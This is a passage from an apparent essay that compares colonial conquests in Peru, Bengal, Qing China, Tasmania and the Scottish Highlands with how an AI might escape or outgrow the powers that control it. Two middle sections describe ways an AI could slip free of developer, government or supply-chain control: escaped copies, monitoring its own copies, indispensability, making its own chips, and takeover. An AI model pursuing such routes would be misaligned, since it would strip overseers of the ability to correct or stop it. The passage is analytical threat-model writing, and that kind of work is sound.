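Even so, the Crown had to make large concessions. La Gasca filled his army with encomenderos and with soldiers who hoped to become encomenderos, and in August 1548 he redistributed the grants. He also licensed new expeditions of conquest and confirmed one of his commanders, Pedro de Valdivia, as governor of Chile. Peru had only about 300 encomenderos among some 5,000 Spaniards, so most of the men who expected a reward could not get a grant. La Gasca wrote to the king that September that he had feared this problem more than any other. A settler named Medina, who had begged him for help in other letters,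 accused him of forgiving robbery and murder in return for gold and silver. As Merluzzi notes, the peace was also incomplete, and another encomendero, Francisco Hernández Girón, led a new revolt in 1553 and 1554.

The settlement also changed royal policy. After the mid-1540s, according to a passage quoted in *The Encomienda in Early Philippine Colonial History*, the Crown stopped trying to end the encomienda all at once and instead tried to control it, restrain its holders and reduce it gradually. Native communities, whom the New Laws had promised to protect, suffered much of the resulting harm.

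But the Crown kept the right to decide who held a grant and on what terms. La Gasca reopened the Audiencia and sent out inspectors, including the two who questioned the Chupaychu in 1549, to report on tribute and the treatment of native people. The Crown had bought off the encomenderos without conceding that Peru was theirs, so it could later replace them with salaried officials.

### Why not slavery?

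The inheritance rule that caused so much trouble is central to Yeager's argument about why the Crown chose the encomienda over outright slavery, which would have been simpler for the colonists. An encomendero could not sell his workers, move them to another region or freely leave them to his heirs. In Yeager's account, these restrictions led to a faster loss of workers and reduced the Crown's revenue by keeping labour in places where it produced little.

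An encomendero might work people to death when a slave owner would spare them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker produces 10 a year for 20 years if treated tolerably and 25 a year for 5 years if driven to death. An encomendero with five years left on his grant gets 50 if he treats the worker tolerably and 125 if he drives him to death. A slave owner can keep the worker or sell him, so he compares 200 with 125 and has a reason to spare him. If the Crown takes a fifth of the output, it gets 40 under slavery and 25 under the encomienda. This assumes replacements are expensive, since an owner who can buy another slave cheaply has much less reason to spare the one he has.

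Yeager thinks the Crown accepted the loss to secure its rule over the colonists and to satisfy an ideological bias against slavery. A family that could own, sell and bequeath thousands of workers would need little from the king.

Pastore (1998), in *Government, Taxation, Coercion, and Ideology*, replied that conceptual and empirical weaknesses in Yeager's analysis put its conclusions in doubt. He questioned whether the Crown chose the encomienda as a system of forced labour to satisfy a bias against slavery, and whether it restricted inheritance to protect its rule. He also questioned whether the choice was a paradox at all, since that would require encomenderos to have had stronger incentives than slave owners to destroy their workforce. Another disputed point was whether the encomienda was a centralising Castilian institution.

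In *Coerced indigenous labor and free mestizo peasantry* (1996), Pastore treats the labour encomienda in colonial Paraguay as a form of tax farming, in which a government lets private individuals collect what its subjects owe. If the same was true of Peru, the Crown was mainly choosing a way to collect tribute, and slavery was not the obvious alternative.

The revolt gives Yeager's security argument some support. Inheritance was among the encomenderos' chief concerns, and a Crown interested only in quick revenue would have had little reason to provoke them over it. But the attempt to end inheritance also produced the worst threat to royal rule in Peru, and the Crown then backed down. So if the Crown restricted inheritance for security, it was weighing the future danger of a hereditary nobility overseas against the immediate danger of revolt, and in 1545 it gave priority to avoiding the revolt.

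### Native lawsuits

An inspector from Spain might visit a district once in a generation, but the people who lived there saw every day what the encomendero or local official did. In *Justice as Checks and Balances*, Franco-Vivanco (2021) argues that the Crown used this knowledge by letting native communities sue. The evidence comes from Mexico, where a special tribunal, the General Indian Court, heard native claims from the 1590s until the end of Spanish rule. Broadstreet's *Indigenous Agency Under Colonization*, Franco-Vivanco's own summary of the research, puts the full collection at 30,000 claims.

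If the Crown mainly wanted to check local elites, its judges should have favoured native claimants when a dispute threatened to strengthen those elites, and been less generous when a ruling would cost the treasury money. In the main comparison of 14,080 claims, which allows for differences between provinces and over time, land claims were about 11 percentage points more likely to succeed than otherwise similar claims. Mistreatment claims were about 4 points more likely to succeed, and tax claims about 3 points less likely. The pattern was stronger before 1700, when land claims had an advantage of 18 points and tax claims a disadvantage of nearly 10. It mostly disappeared under the eighteenth-century Bourbon kings, though land claims kept a small advantage.

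Only about 8 percent of claims show a favourable outcome in a sample of 1,893 from 1589 to 1688, which the historian Lesley Byrd Simpson had copied from the archives. Franco-Vivanco identified outcomes by searching for key terms, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. At least 36 percent of the claims accused local officials and 15 percent accused local elites, while 41 percent had no identifiable defendant in the notes. In provinces where the encomienda had already ended, the share accusing officials rose to 42 percent. The Crown evidently still needed informants after replacing the encomenderos, because its salaried officials also abused their positions.

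Franco-Vivanco argues that the court helped protect communities from population decline, but the statistical support is thin. Provinces with more favourable rulings in one decade were slightly less likely to lose population in the next, and the estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Galan compares places on either side of colonial court boundaries and finds more lasting effects. Regions where the state had greater legal capacity relative to the settlers were more prosperous then and still are today.

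The Crown thus took wealth out of the colonies and also restrained the men who collected it. It restrained them selectively, and native claimants benefited most when their interests matched the Crown's.

### Who could play the Crown to an AI?

An AI would have a home power if someone outside its immediate reach controlled things it still needed, such as legal authority or supplies. There are at least three candidates for that role.

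The developer is the closest match to a king who issues commissions. It holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), can retrain or shut down the copies it runs, and owns the accounts and contracts through which the AI deals with others. It would lose this power over a copy that escaped to computers outside its control. It could also lose it with every copy still in place, if it relied on the AI to write its security software and check the behaviour of other copies. The developer would then hear only from the AI, which is in Gonzalo's position, whereas the Spanish court in 1545 could question envoys from both sides of the revolt. The developer might also see the danger but hesitate to act because the AI was earning most of its income, much as the Crown put up with encomenderos who sent it silver.

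A government, unlike a company, can seize a data centre, freeze bank accounts, cancel contracts and arrest people who help an outlawed system. As long as banks, suppliers and employees want to stay within the law, an AI without legal standing has something like Gonzalo's problem, because everyone who works for it has a reason to accept a pardon. The government loses this advantage if officials and soldiers no longer obey it, if they can't do their jobs without the AI, or if another state shelters the AI. Almost three years passed between the court's debate in June 1545 and the victory at Jaquijahuana. The Crown could act slowly because Gonzalo could not make Peru independent of Spanish trade in that time. An AI that was improving quickly might use a much shorter delay to end the dependence the government was relying on.

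An AI would depend on chips and electricity much as the conquerors depended on trade with Spain. Whoever controls the supply has power over the AI even if neither it nor anyone working for it recognises the authority of a king or a court. Cutting the power stops a data centre at once, but only if somebody knows which data centre to cut off and can get to the switch. Withholding new chips is much slower, because the installed ones keep running for years. Control is also split among chip designers, factories, power companies and data-centre owners in several countries, who would have to act together. They would lose this control if hospitals, banks and the power grid relied so heavily on the same machines that nobody dared to switch them off. They would lose it permanently once the AI could produce its own chips and power.

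All three would find it harder than La Gasca did to divide the opposing side. He won because Gonzalo's captains had families, estates and ambitions of their own, and he could offer each of them something. The three could make similar offers to an AI's human employees, but copies of a single AI might refuse if they all wanted the same outcome and did not care which copies survived to see it.

### A Pizarro who needs no title

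An AI able to break free of all three would be like a Pizarro who needed neither a title nor Spanish ships, and whose supporters did not want a royal pardon. La Gasca would have nothing to offer them. This is true almost by definition of an AI that has completed a takeover, since no home power could still dismiss it. There would then be no equivalent of the Crown's limits on tribute or its courts for native claimants, unless the AI wanted something similar for its own reasons.

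The reply is less convincing about an AI that only appears to have won. By early 1546 Gonzalo had killed the king's representative, and his men controlled the only practical route from Spain. He must have looked free of the Crown, but he lost because the people he relied on still wanted things that only the king could give them securely. An AI that had outwitted its developer but still needed technicians, suppliers and a legal owner for its data centres could be vulnerable in the same way.

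Gonzalo's years in power also give a hint of what conquerors do with institutions when their home government can't reach them. The encomiendas continued, as expected in a revolt of encomenderos. The chronicler Garcilaso de la Vega, whom Drigo cites with a warning that he favoured Gonzalo, reports that the rebel governor carefully collected the king's fifth. Gonzalo also banned the use of native people as porters, as one of the New Laws did. Late in the revolt, though, the rebels spent royal revenue on the war. The encomienda could survive without the king's constant supervision because the settlers themselves wanted the tribute to continue. It is harder to tell whether Gonzalo would have kept the limits on it, because he hoped throughout that Charles would confirm him as governor.

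## Bengal and Qing China: a weak home government, and none

Gonzalo Pizarro's revolt failed because his men still needed the king of Spain. The English East India Company, a trading company with a royal charter, had less to fear from its own government when it took over Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s. A letter took about six months to reach London, and Parliament passed no law on how the Company should govern until sixteen years after its first great victory. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644 and then conquered the rest of China, answered to nobody outside their own court. Both the Company and the Manchus kept the old tax system and many of the people who ran it, which suggests that pressure from a home government is not the only reason conquerors keep institutions.

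### A bargain and a title

The Nawab of Bengal was nominally a governor for the Mughal emperor but ruled independently. In 1757 Robert Clive, the Company's commander, made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, one of the Nawab's generals. Mir Jafar changed sides at the battle of Plassey, and Clive made him Nawab. Mir Jafar gave the British officers and troops about £1.24 million. The Company's men replaced him with Mir Qasim in 1760, restored him in 1763 and installed his son in 1765. The four accessions brought them about £2.2 million in presents, as well as £3.8 million in compensation claims.

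Mir Qasim paid what he owed and gave the Company the revenues of three districts, but he fell out with its employees over trade. The Company's imports and exports were exempt from internal customs duties. Its employees traded on their own account inside Bengal, in goods such as salt and tobacco, and claimed the same exemption, so local merchants who paid the duties could not compete. Mir Qasim abolished the duties for everyone. With two members dissenting, the Company's council in Calcutta protested that equal treatment was a breach of faith, and the dispute led to war. The Company defeated him in 1763 and beat a larger coalition, which included the emperor Shah Alam, at Buxar in October 1764.

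Clive then asked the defeated emperor, Shah Alam, for a legal title. Banglapedia's *Diwani* explains that a Mughal province originally had two heads, both appointed by the emperor so that each would check the other. The nazim ran the civil administration, and the diwan collected the taxes and sent the emperor his share. The Nawabs had taken over the diwan's office, and Shah Alam had received nothing from Bengal for a long time. In August 1765 he granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in return for 2.6 million rupees a year. The Company also agreed to pay the Nawab, who was still a minor, 5.3 million rupees a year for his household and the civil administration, and it kept the rest. Clive told the directors in London to expect about 25 million rupees in revenue and a clear gain of 12.2 million, or £1.65 million, though he put the Nawab's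 allowance at only 4.2 million.

The Mughal emperor had no real power, so his grant of the right to tax added nothing to the Company's military strength. Roy (2023), in *The Permanent Settlement and the Emergence of a British State*, argues that the Company had to pose as the heir to an Indian tradition so that taxpayers would accept its demands as legitimate. It had neither the resources nor the desire to coerce the local magnates. The rebels in Peru could seek a title only from their own king, whereas the Company got its ships, officers and trade from Britain but its right to tax from the emperor. A home government has less to withhold from a conqueror that can get legal title from the conquered side.

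The Company also left revenue collection to the people who already did it. Clive appointed an experienced Muslim official, Reza Khan, as both deputy diwan and deputy nazim, so he represented the Company in one office and the Nawab in the other. Sitab Roy, a Hindu official, supervised collections in Bihar. Below them were the zamindars, hereditary local magnates who took rent from the cultivators and passed revenue up to the state. This double government spared the Company the work of administration but made it hard for anyone in Bengal to know who was responsible. Harry Verelst, who followed Clive as governor, wrote that people no longer knew whom to obey.

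### Revenue and famine

The accounts that the Company later gave the House of Commons show what the diwani brought in. The figures are in millions of pounds, for years running from May to April:

| | 1765–66 | 1766–67 | 1767–68 | 1768–69 | 1769–70 | 1770–71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross collection | 2.26 | 3.81 | 3.61 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.33 |
| Left after all expenses | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

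The first year is probably low because the grant came in August. Roy puts revenue at 14 million rupees in 1728, under the Nawabs, and at about double that by 1776. The Company was not responsible for all of that increase. The Nawabs had raised taxes in the 1740s to fight the Marathas, and Mir Qasim had again extracted more from the zamindars. The price of rice rose fivefold over the period, so the 1776 revenue would have bought only about two-fifths as much rice as the 1728 revenue. Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal from 1772, concluded that the real burden had fallen. His rival Philip Francis replied that heavy taxes were themselves pushing prices up. Roy thinks the dispute cannot be settled.

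The Company used part of the surplus to buy Indian goods and sell them in London, so Bengal was in effect paying for its own exports. Roy thinks this drain was small, because revenue was about 8 percent of Bengal's output in 1763, at most a third of it went on such purchases, and the profit on them was smaller still. But Bengal lost the goods whether or not the Company made a profit, and a third of 8 percent is almost 3 percent of the province's output. Roy argues more convincingly that the practice did not last, because the Company's costs soon rose and it began to buy its goods with borrowed money.

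Grain prices rose early in 1769, and the rains stopped too soon that autumn. In November the council in Calcutta warned London that revenue would suffer, but proposed no relief measures. By the following May it was reporting that more than a third of the people in Purnea, a once fertile district, had died. Officials made some attempt to stop hoarding and exports, and they imported a little grain. Meanwhile, agents of the Company's employees bought up rice to sell at famine prices and forced farmers to give up the seed for the next harvest. Members of the council later estimated that a third of Bengal's population, about ten million people, had died. Modern estimates go as low as one million.

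Gross collections in the famine year were only 12 percent lower than the year before. If a third of the taxpayers had died, each survivor was paying about a third more on average. Hastings wrote in 1772 that the net collections of 1771 had exceeded even those of 1768 because the revenue had been "violently kept up to its former standard". Mexican tribute had shrunk as households disappeared, but in Bengal the Company set a sum for a whole estate, and collectors could charge the remaining cultivators for those who had gone. One landholder complained in the 1770s that collectors on her estate were doing this.

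Roy doubts that such a weak government could have caused the famine or stopped it. Roy calculates that the government's entire revenue of 15 million rupees, spent on rice at famine prices, would have fed the most affected people for ten days of a famine that lasted more than 300. The gross collection was nearer 25 million rupees, but even that would have fed them for only about seventeen days. These figures are good evidence that the Company could not have prevented most of the deaths. They are a weaker defence of its conduct, since it could still have saved some people, and leaving farmers their seed would have cost the treasury nothing.

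### An attempt to do without the zamindars

In 1772 the directors told Hastings to end the double government. The Company dismissed Reza Khan, moved the treasury to Calcutta, sent British collectors into the districts and auctioned five-year rights to collect each estate's revenue.

The Company held the auctions to find out how much revenue the land could yield, which it suspected the zamindars of hiding. The Mughal registers were out of date because floods, wars and the famine had changed which land people farmed. Roy explains that bidders in an auction reveal what they believe an asset is worth. In Bengal, however, people with little to lose could bid more than an estate would yield, strip it to make the first payment and then default. An outsider who bid honestly still had to collect from tenants who were used to obeying the old zamindar, and the zamindar could obstruct him.

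The Company had taken over a tax system, but the most useful knowledge of it was unwritten and held by the people the Company was trying to bypass. Two decades of short leases and failed collections followed. In 1793, under the Permanent Settlement, the Company recognised the zamindars as owners of their estates and fixed their payments forever. Many historians have seen this as an attempt to copy English landlordism. Roy argues that the Company compromised because it needed a steady income to keep an army and could not value the land by itself. Either way, after decades of ruling Bengal, the Company still could not raise a stable revenue without the old intermediaries.

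### Parliament and the Company's money

The directors banned their employees' private trade in 1764 and again in 1765. On 18 September 1765 Clive and other senior men signed a contract to carry on the trade in salt, betel nut and tobacco for a year, even if the directors ordered them to stop. Twelve days later Clive wrote to the directors about the corruption he had found in Bengal and his resolve to remain incorruptible. The directors refused to approve the trade, on the grounds that earlier fortunes had come from "the most tyrannic and oppressive conduct that was ever known", but it went on for two more years.

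Parliament had its own reasons for leaving the Company alone. In 1767 ministers considered whether the new territories belonged to the Crown, and settled for £400,000 a year from the Company. Clive had sat in the House of Commons since 1761, and other men who came home rich from India bought seats there. Some members owned Company stock, whose dividends now depended on Bengal. A conqueror can therefore corrupt the government that is supposed to restrain it, and much of the money can be legal. A government that relied on taxes from an AI company, or whose legislators owned its shares, might be just as slow to act.

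Parliament's position improved when the Company ran short of money. In 1772, after the famine and years of rising military costs, the Company asked for a loan. The government lent it £1.4 million, and Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773. Hastings became governor-general, with a council of four who could outvote him. Three of the four came from England and had no ties to the Company's old business. The Act also provided for a Supreme Court in Calcutta.

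The new council helped at least one petitioner. Rani Bhavani held Rajshahi, one of the largest estates in Bengal. After floods ruined the crops in 1773, she fell behind on her payments, and the Company appointed a contractor to collect the revenue instead. In October 1774 Hastings resolved to take the estate from her permanently and give her a pension. She wrote that the contractor's men had seized even seed grain and plough bullocks, and offered to pay the same revenue herself. In 1775 the council's majority let her manage her lands again, a decision Hastings never fully accepted.

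Cultivators rarely had that kind of access. In Dinajpur in the early 1780s, an agent appointed from Calcutta imprisoned landholders and flogged cultivators until they rebelled, and soldiers put the rebellion down with great cruelty.

Select committees published many of these abuses in 1782 and 1783. Charles James Fox then introduced a bill to hand the government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would treat its supporters as his enemies, and the House of Lords rejected it. William Pitt's gentler India Act of 1784 put the Company's civil, military and revenue business under six commissioners appointed by the Crown, but left the directors in control of trade and most appointments. Britain took 27 years after Plassey to establish firm control over its own conquerors, and did so partly on terms the Company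 could accept.

### The Manchus move in

The Manchus came from the north-east, beyond the Great Wall. They had already set up Chinese-style ministries and proclaimed their own dynasty, the Qing, when a rebel army overthrew the Ming emperor in Beijing in 1644. A Ming general let them through the Wall to fight the rebels. The Manchus took Beijing and moved their court there from Shengjing (now Shenyang) the same year.

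The Qing kept the Ming's six ministries, which handled personnel, revenue, rites, war, justice and public works. They based their taxes on the Ming quotas of the late sixteenth century and cancelled the surcharges that the last Ming emperors had added to pay for their wars. By 1646 they were holding the civil service examinations again. These tested candidates on the Confucian classics, so educated Chinese families could go on preparing their sons for the same careers.

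Many Ming officials went on to serve the Qing. Chen Mingxia had served the Ming and then the rebels before he joined the Qing in early 1645. By 1648 he was minister of personnel, alongside a Manchu minister of equal rank, but the Qing executed him in 1654.

That pairing was widespread at the top of the government. *Manchus and Han*, a history of relations between the two peoples, describes how the Qing reserved about half the highest posts in the capital for the conquerors and left the other half to the Han, the Chinese majority. Lower posts were divided less evenly. At the Board of Revenue, the Qing reserved 97 of the 141 middle-ranking posts for the conquerors, along with another 141 junior posts for scribes who worked in Manchu. A Chinese minister could therefore run the inherited paperwork, but the conquerors had someone beside him and many more people below him who could read it and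 report on it. The East India Company had nothing like this in its early years in Bengal, and it complained constantly that local officials were deceiving it.

The conquerors belonged to the Eight Banners, a hereditary organisation of soldiers and their families that also included Mongols and some Chinese. Moll-Murata (2016) puts this ruling group at about 2 percent of the population. China had roughly 125 to 150 million people at the start of the dynasty, according to SamuraiWiki (2015), citing the historian Benjamin Elman. That implies some 2.5 to 3 million conquerors, including their wives and children. For the late nineteenth century, *Manchus and Han* estimates about 300,000 banner soldiers and a total banner population of six million, slightly more than 1 percent of the country. Because half the top posts were reserved for that 1 percent, a banner person was roughly a hundred times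 as likely as a Chinese person to hold one. This minority kept power for 267 years (*A Demographic estimate of the population of the Qing eight banners*, 2016).

The institutions that survived the Qing conquest were mainly those that taxed and administered the Chinese. Qing troops massacred civilians in Yangzhou and Jiading in 1645, and the government forced Chinese men to shave their foreheads and wear a queue. It also evicted the occupants of land it wanted for its own people. It expelled the Chinese residents of Beijing's Inner City to make room for the banners, and gave banner soldiers and bondservants much of the farmland within about 170 miles of the capital.

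### Nobody else to complain to

In the Manchu case, no home power granted the title to rule or decided to keep the ministries. The Qing emperors claimed the mandate of heaven, the traditional Chinese justification for a new dynasty, and moved into the old dynasty's palace. But like the Spaniards, the Manchus were few, wanted revenue and found officials who knew how to collect it. So conquerors can inherit institutions without a home power, at least when they want to live off the conquered and find a working bureaucracy.

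Having no home government may even have encouraged the Manchus to look after China. Edmund Burke made a similar argument about India in the 1783 debate on Fox's bill. He said that earlier invaders had been brutal, but their violence subsided because "they made the conquered country their own" and their children had to live with the results. Young Englishmen, he argued, came to make a quick fortune and took it home. The case against short encomienda grants was similar. Qing China is consistent with Burke's view. Its population roughly tripled, to 400 million or more in the nineteenth century, although better food supplies explain much of that growth and the first decades of the conquest were extremely violent.

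The Chinese had no authority to turn to outside the conquerors' control. They could petition higher officials, and the Qing kept the Censorate, the Ming agency that investigated misconduct. But the Censorate answered to the emperor, and the conquerors held half its top posts. Civil officials generally had no jurisdiction over banner people, so a dispute between a Chinese villager and a bannerman required a joint hearing with the bannerman's commander. The penalties were also unequal. In one early nineteenth-century case, a bannerman who had accidentally killed a boy received a hundred lashes and sixty days in the cangue, a heavy wooden collar. A Chinese offender would have received a hundred blows of the heavy bamboo rod and lifelong exile a thousand miles away.

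Parliament could investigate the Company's conduct in Bengal, even though it was far away and partly bought. The House of Commons was doing so within three years of the famine, and in the 1780s it impeached Hastings, though the Lords acquitted him. No comparable body could investigate what the Qing armies did at Yangzhou. In 1903, more than 250 years after the massacre, Chinese revolutionaries cited reprinted accounts of it as a reason to overthrow the dynasty.

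The Spanish Crown's courts had given native communities a similar outlet for complaints against settlers. An AI without a home government might have as much reason as the Manchus to keep ministries and tax offices running, but only the limits it set for itself would protect its subjects.

In these two conquests, even the limits that the conquerors set on themselves had a material basis. The Company paid its army and its shareholders out of Bengal's taxes. The Qing barred banner people from trade and supported the banner soldiers largely from public revenue, so the conquerors' own families would have gone hungry if Chinese farmers had stopped paying. Both conquerors could mistreat their subjects badly, but they still needed subjects to tax. A ruler who wanted only the land would not have that constraint.

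## Tasmania and Sutherland: land wanted without its people

In the early nineteenth century, British settlers in Tasmania and the owners of the Sutherland estate in northern Scotland both wanted grassland for sheep, but other people lived on it. The settlers fought the Aboriginal Tasmanians until the colonial government shipped about 200 survivors to a smaller island. The Sutherland estate evicted thousands of its tenants under ordinary Scottish property law. Unlike the conquerors of Mexico, Bengal and China, the settlers and the estate could make more from the land without its people. Their position is closer to that of an AI that has no use for human workers.

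### A war over grassland

Britain founded its first settlement in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803. Estimates of the Aboriginal population at the time range from 3,000 to 10,000. The historian Nicholas Clements estimated 3,000 to 4,000, and Lyndall Ryan about 7,000, spread among nine nations. Aboriginal Tasmanians lived by hunting and gathering, and no ruler collected tribute from them. For more than a decade there was little fighting, and the colonists, a few thousand at most, kept to outposts on two rivers.

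More settlers came after the Napoleonic Wars, and by the mid-1820s they were spreading quickly into the interior. In a review of Clements's history of the conflict for The Conversation's *Noted works*, Ryan reports that Clements found two triggers for war. White men outnumbered white women six to one, and convict stockmen abducted, raped and often killed Aboriginal women. Sheep also took over the hunting grounds. When Aboriginal people speared the animals or drove them off, magistrates sent out armed parties, which surrounded the nearest camp at night and shot the people in it.

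Aboriginal attacks rose from 20 in 1824 to 259 in 1830 and killed 223 colonists in all, according to Clements in The Conversation's *Tasmania's Black War*. Governor George Arthur declared martial law in November 1828 and soon had nearly half the colony's soldiers on patrol. In 1830 he sent out 2,200 men, a tenth of the colony's population, in a seven-week sweep known as the Black Line. Right Now's *Reconciliation in Tasmania* calls the sweep "a total failure". George Augustus Robinson, a religious zealot working with Aboriginal emissaries, then persuaded the remaining groups to surrender. Ryan and the historian Henry Reynolds argue that the governor made a verbal treaty with one leader, Mannalargenna, promising his people sanctuary and care if they left Tasmania. The government sent the survivors to Flinders Island. Of the roughly 180 people who lived at the settlement there between 1833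 and 1847, about 130 died. Thousands of people in Tasmania identify as Aboriginal today.

Historians have disputed the number of killings. Ryan estimated that colonists killed four Aboriginal people for every colonist who died, while Keith Windschuttle claimed that two colonists died for every Aboriginal person. Windschuttle's ratio would mean about 110 Aboriginal deaths, but Clements found evidence for 306 specific killings and thinks the true number was perhaps twice that. So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* puts the number killed at about 600 of the 1,000 people in the eastern war zone, or more than one person in eight each year for eight years. Clements thinks most of the island's original inhabitants died of disease, fighting among themselves and the general upheaval the colonists had brought.

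From 1803 to the early 1830s, Tasmania's Aboriginal population fell by about 93 percent if Clements's lowest figure is right, and by about 97 percent if Ryan's is. Central Mexico lost a similar share of its people in the century after the conquest, but the Crown's officials kept collecting tribute from the survivors. Part of the difference is that Tasmania's 200 survivors were too few to support a treasury, as Mexico's million could. But the colonists had built nothing like the encomienda in Tasmania even when there were several thousand people to put under it.

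The colonists did need workers, but Britain sent convicts to herd the sheep. More than three-quarters of the colonists who died in the war were single male convicts or ex-convicts. Without convict labour, the settlers might have had a reason to keep the Aboriginal population in place. Britain also gave Aboriginal people very little protection. Arthur's government used picture boards to promise equal justice to black and white while its patrols were shooting people in their camps. The British government had no stake in the Aboriginal Tasmanians comparable to the Spanish Crown's interest in native taxpayers and informants.

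### Wolfe's two kinds of colony

Patrick Wolfe, a historian of colonialism, generalised this pattern. As E-International Relations summarises his argument, most colonisers preserve native society because they profit from exploiting it. Settlers, however, want the land itself and intend to stay. Their claim to it is insecure while another society lives there, so they try to eliminate that society. In an interview on The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, Wolfe says elimination can take the form of assimilation as well as killing, because assimilation gets rid of native people by turning them into settlers.

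The main objection is that real colonies don't divide so neatly. Wolfe says in the interview that the settlers' colonisation of native North America went together with the enslavement of Africans. The settlers there depended heavily on other people's labour, though much of it did not come from the people whose land they had taken.

The same colonists could also want both land and native labour, and what they got depended on where they settled. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) gives an example from South America. In 1536 a large Spanish expedition founded Buenos Aires in a thinly populated region, where it could not enslave enough people to grow its food. Starvation drove the Spaniards upriver to Asunción, in what is now Paraguay, where they enslaved the larger native population. Argentina was colonised later, with a higher proportion of European settlers and little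 forced labour.

Wolfe's distinction is therefore more useful for describing what a ruler wants from a particular group at a particular time than for classifying whole colonies.

### Dense and sparse colonies

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to show that population density had this kind of effect throughout European colonialism. They distinguish institutions that give a broad section of society secure property from extractive institutions, which concentrate power in a small elite and leave most people at high risk of losing what they own. They argue that Europeans set up or took over extractive institutions where there were many people to tax or force to work. In sparsely populated regions, Europeans could settle in large numbers, and they wanted secure property because they would live under the rules themselves.

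Their main test with density compares 91 former colonies:

$$\ln y_i = \alpha - 0.38 \ln d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is a country's income per person in 1995 and $d_i$ is the number of people per unit of arable land in 1500. A country that was 10 percent denser in 1500 was about 4 percent poorer in 1995. Bolivia had been seven times as densely settled as Argentina, so the equation predicts that Argentina should be about twice as rich. (The paper gives the prediction as three times, close to the actual gap, but $7^{0.38}$ is only 2.1.)

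Two other results bear more closely on inheritance than income, which is an indirect sign of what colonisers did. Europeans made up an average of 19 percent of the population in 1900 in the sparser half of the sample, compared with 5 percent in the denser half. Countries that were more densely populated in 1500 also gave property less protection against expropriation in 1985–95 and placed fewer constraints on their rulers, both in 1990 and in their first year of independence. Density accounts for about 16 percent of the variation in protection against expropriation, so even on these figures other factors mattered a great deal.

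The figures themselves are weak. They come from a 1978 atlas of world population by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that many of its early entries are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones often estimated a country's population from their impression of its economy, so using their numbers to measure prosperity is partly circular. They also gave Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900.

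Guinnane says that Acemoglu and his co-authors use the atlas about as carefully as anyone can. As one precaution, they predicted each country's population density in 1500 from its density in 1000 and used the prediction in place of the recorded figure, which gave a similar estimate of −0.31. This removes random errors only if the errors for the two dates are unrelated. That seems unlikely, because McEvedy and Jones seem to have filled in many populations by assuming a round rate of growth. In the atlas, a fifth of the countries have populations that exactly double between 1000 and 1500.

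Bandyopadhyay and Green (2010), in *The reversal of fortune thesis reconsidered*, replaced the density figures with better ones and found that the relationship was no longer robust. They conclude that, at best, the only formerly poor colonies to overtake formerly rich ones were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, found that the reversal holds for territories but not for peoples, since the descendants of populations that were more developed in 1500 still tend to be better off, wherever they now live. If so, Australia and the United States grew rich largely because people from richer societies moved in and replaced or outnumbered the people already there.

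These criticisms weaken the theory of economic growth more than the claim about displacement, since nobody disputes that settlers took over in those four countries. But four countries, all of which became mainly British colonies, are weak evidence for a general law about population density.

Even with better population figures, population density would be confounded with existing institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues come close to saying this when they note that densely settled areas often already had a system of taxes or tribute, and that a large population made it profitable to take over. Dense regions therefore tended to have both labour and a tax system that a conqueror could use, while sparse regions had neither. Settlers in a place like Tasmania may have displaced the inhabitants because they did not need their labour, or because they found no state through which to command it. Separating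 the two explanations requires a place with well-established institutions where the people in charge came to prefer the land empty.

### The Sutherland clearances

The Scottish Highlands had landlords, leases, rents and courts, and no overseas power had recently conquered them. Clan chiefs let land to tacksmen, leaseholders who were often the chief's relatives, and the tacksmen sublet it to farmers in small townships. The farmers paid in produce, labour and, when the chief called for it, military service. The central government did not keep order in the Highlands, so chiefs needed armed men and had good reason to want many tenants.

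That reason disappeared after 1746, when the government defeated the last Jacobite rising at Culloden and Parliament abolished the chiefs' private courts. The chiefs, who had already begun to think of themselves as commercial landlords, could now judge tenants mainly by the rent they paid. They restricted the tacksmen's right to sublet to collect rent directly from the farmers, much as the Spanish Crown had bypassed the encomenderos, and then began to consider whether the farmers were worth keeping.

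A sheep farmer with capital could offer much more rent for a valley than its townships could, and the landlord had one rent to collect instead of dozens. A tenant who stocked Cheviot sheep could pay twice as much as one with the hardier Blackface breed. But Cheviots needed low ground in winter, and the low ground was usually where people grew their crops, so farming Cheviots required a more complete eviction.

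In an invented example, 40 families in a valley each pay an estate £5 a year in rent, £200 in total, and a sheep farmer offers £500. Moving the families would cost the estate £1,000, which it can borrow at 5 percent, or £50 a year, so it would gain £250 a year by evicting them. To stay, each family would have to pay more than £11 a year, which may be more than it can earn from the land. The families lose the valley because someone else can pay more for it, even though their farming is as productive as before.

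The Countess of Sutherland and her husband, who had come into a fortune from an English canal, carried out the best-known clearances in the early nineteenth century. They are commonly said to have removed 15,000 people, or 3,000 families, and replaced them with 131,000 sheep. Strathnaver, one of the valleys they cleared, had 49 townships. At the largest, Rosal, archaeologists later found the remains of 70 buildings.

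The estate still had a use for the tenants, so it moved them from the valleys to smallholdings on the coast, called crofts. It planned to make the crofts too small to live on, so that the tenants would have to take work in industries such as fishing. Elsewhere on the coast, landlords wanted workers to gather and burn kelp, a seaweed with industrial uses. The Countess sincerely believed that the people would be better off, and she could not understand their complaints. Patrick Sellar, one of the agents who ran the clearances, thought eviction could help others rise in the world, as his own family had after a landlord evicted his grandfather.

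The coastal industries declined after the Napoleonic Wars, and the price of kelp fell from £9 a ton in 1823 to less than £4 in 1828. Highland landlords then increasingly expelled people from their estates, often by cancelling their unpaid rent and paying their fares to North America or, later, Australia. The expulsions peaked during the potato famine of 1846 to 1855. The falling value of labour was only one cause, alongside debt, famine and population growth. Still, landlords had moved people around while they expected to profit from their work, and sent them overseas once they no longer did. The Highland population as a whole kept growing until about 1851, when it reached roughly 300,000, so the expulsions did not come close to emptying the region.

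### What the courts did

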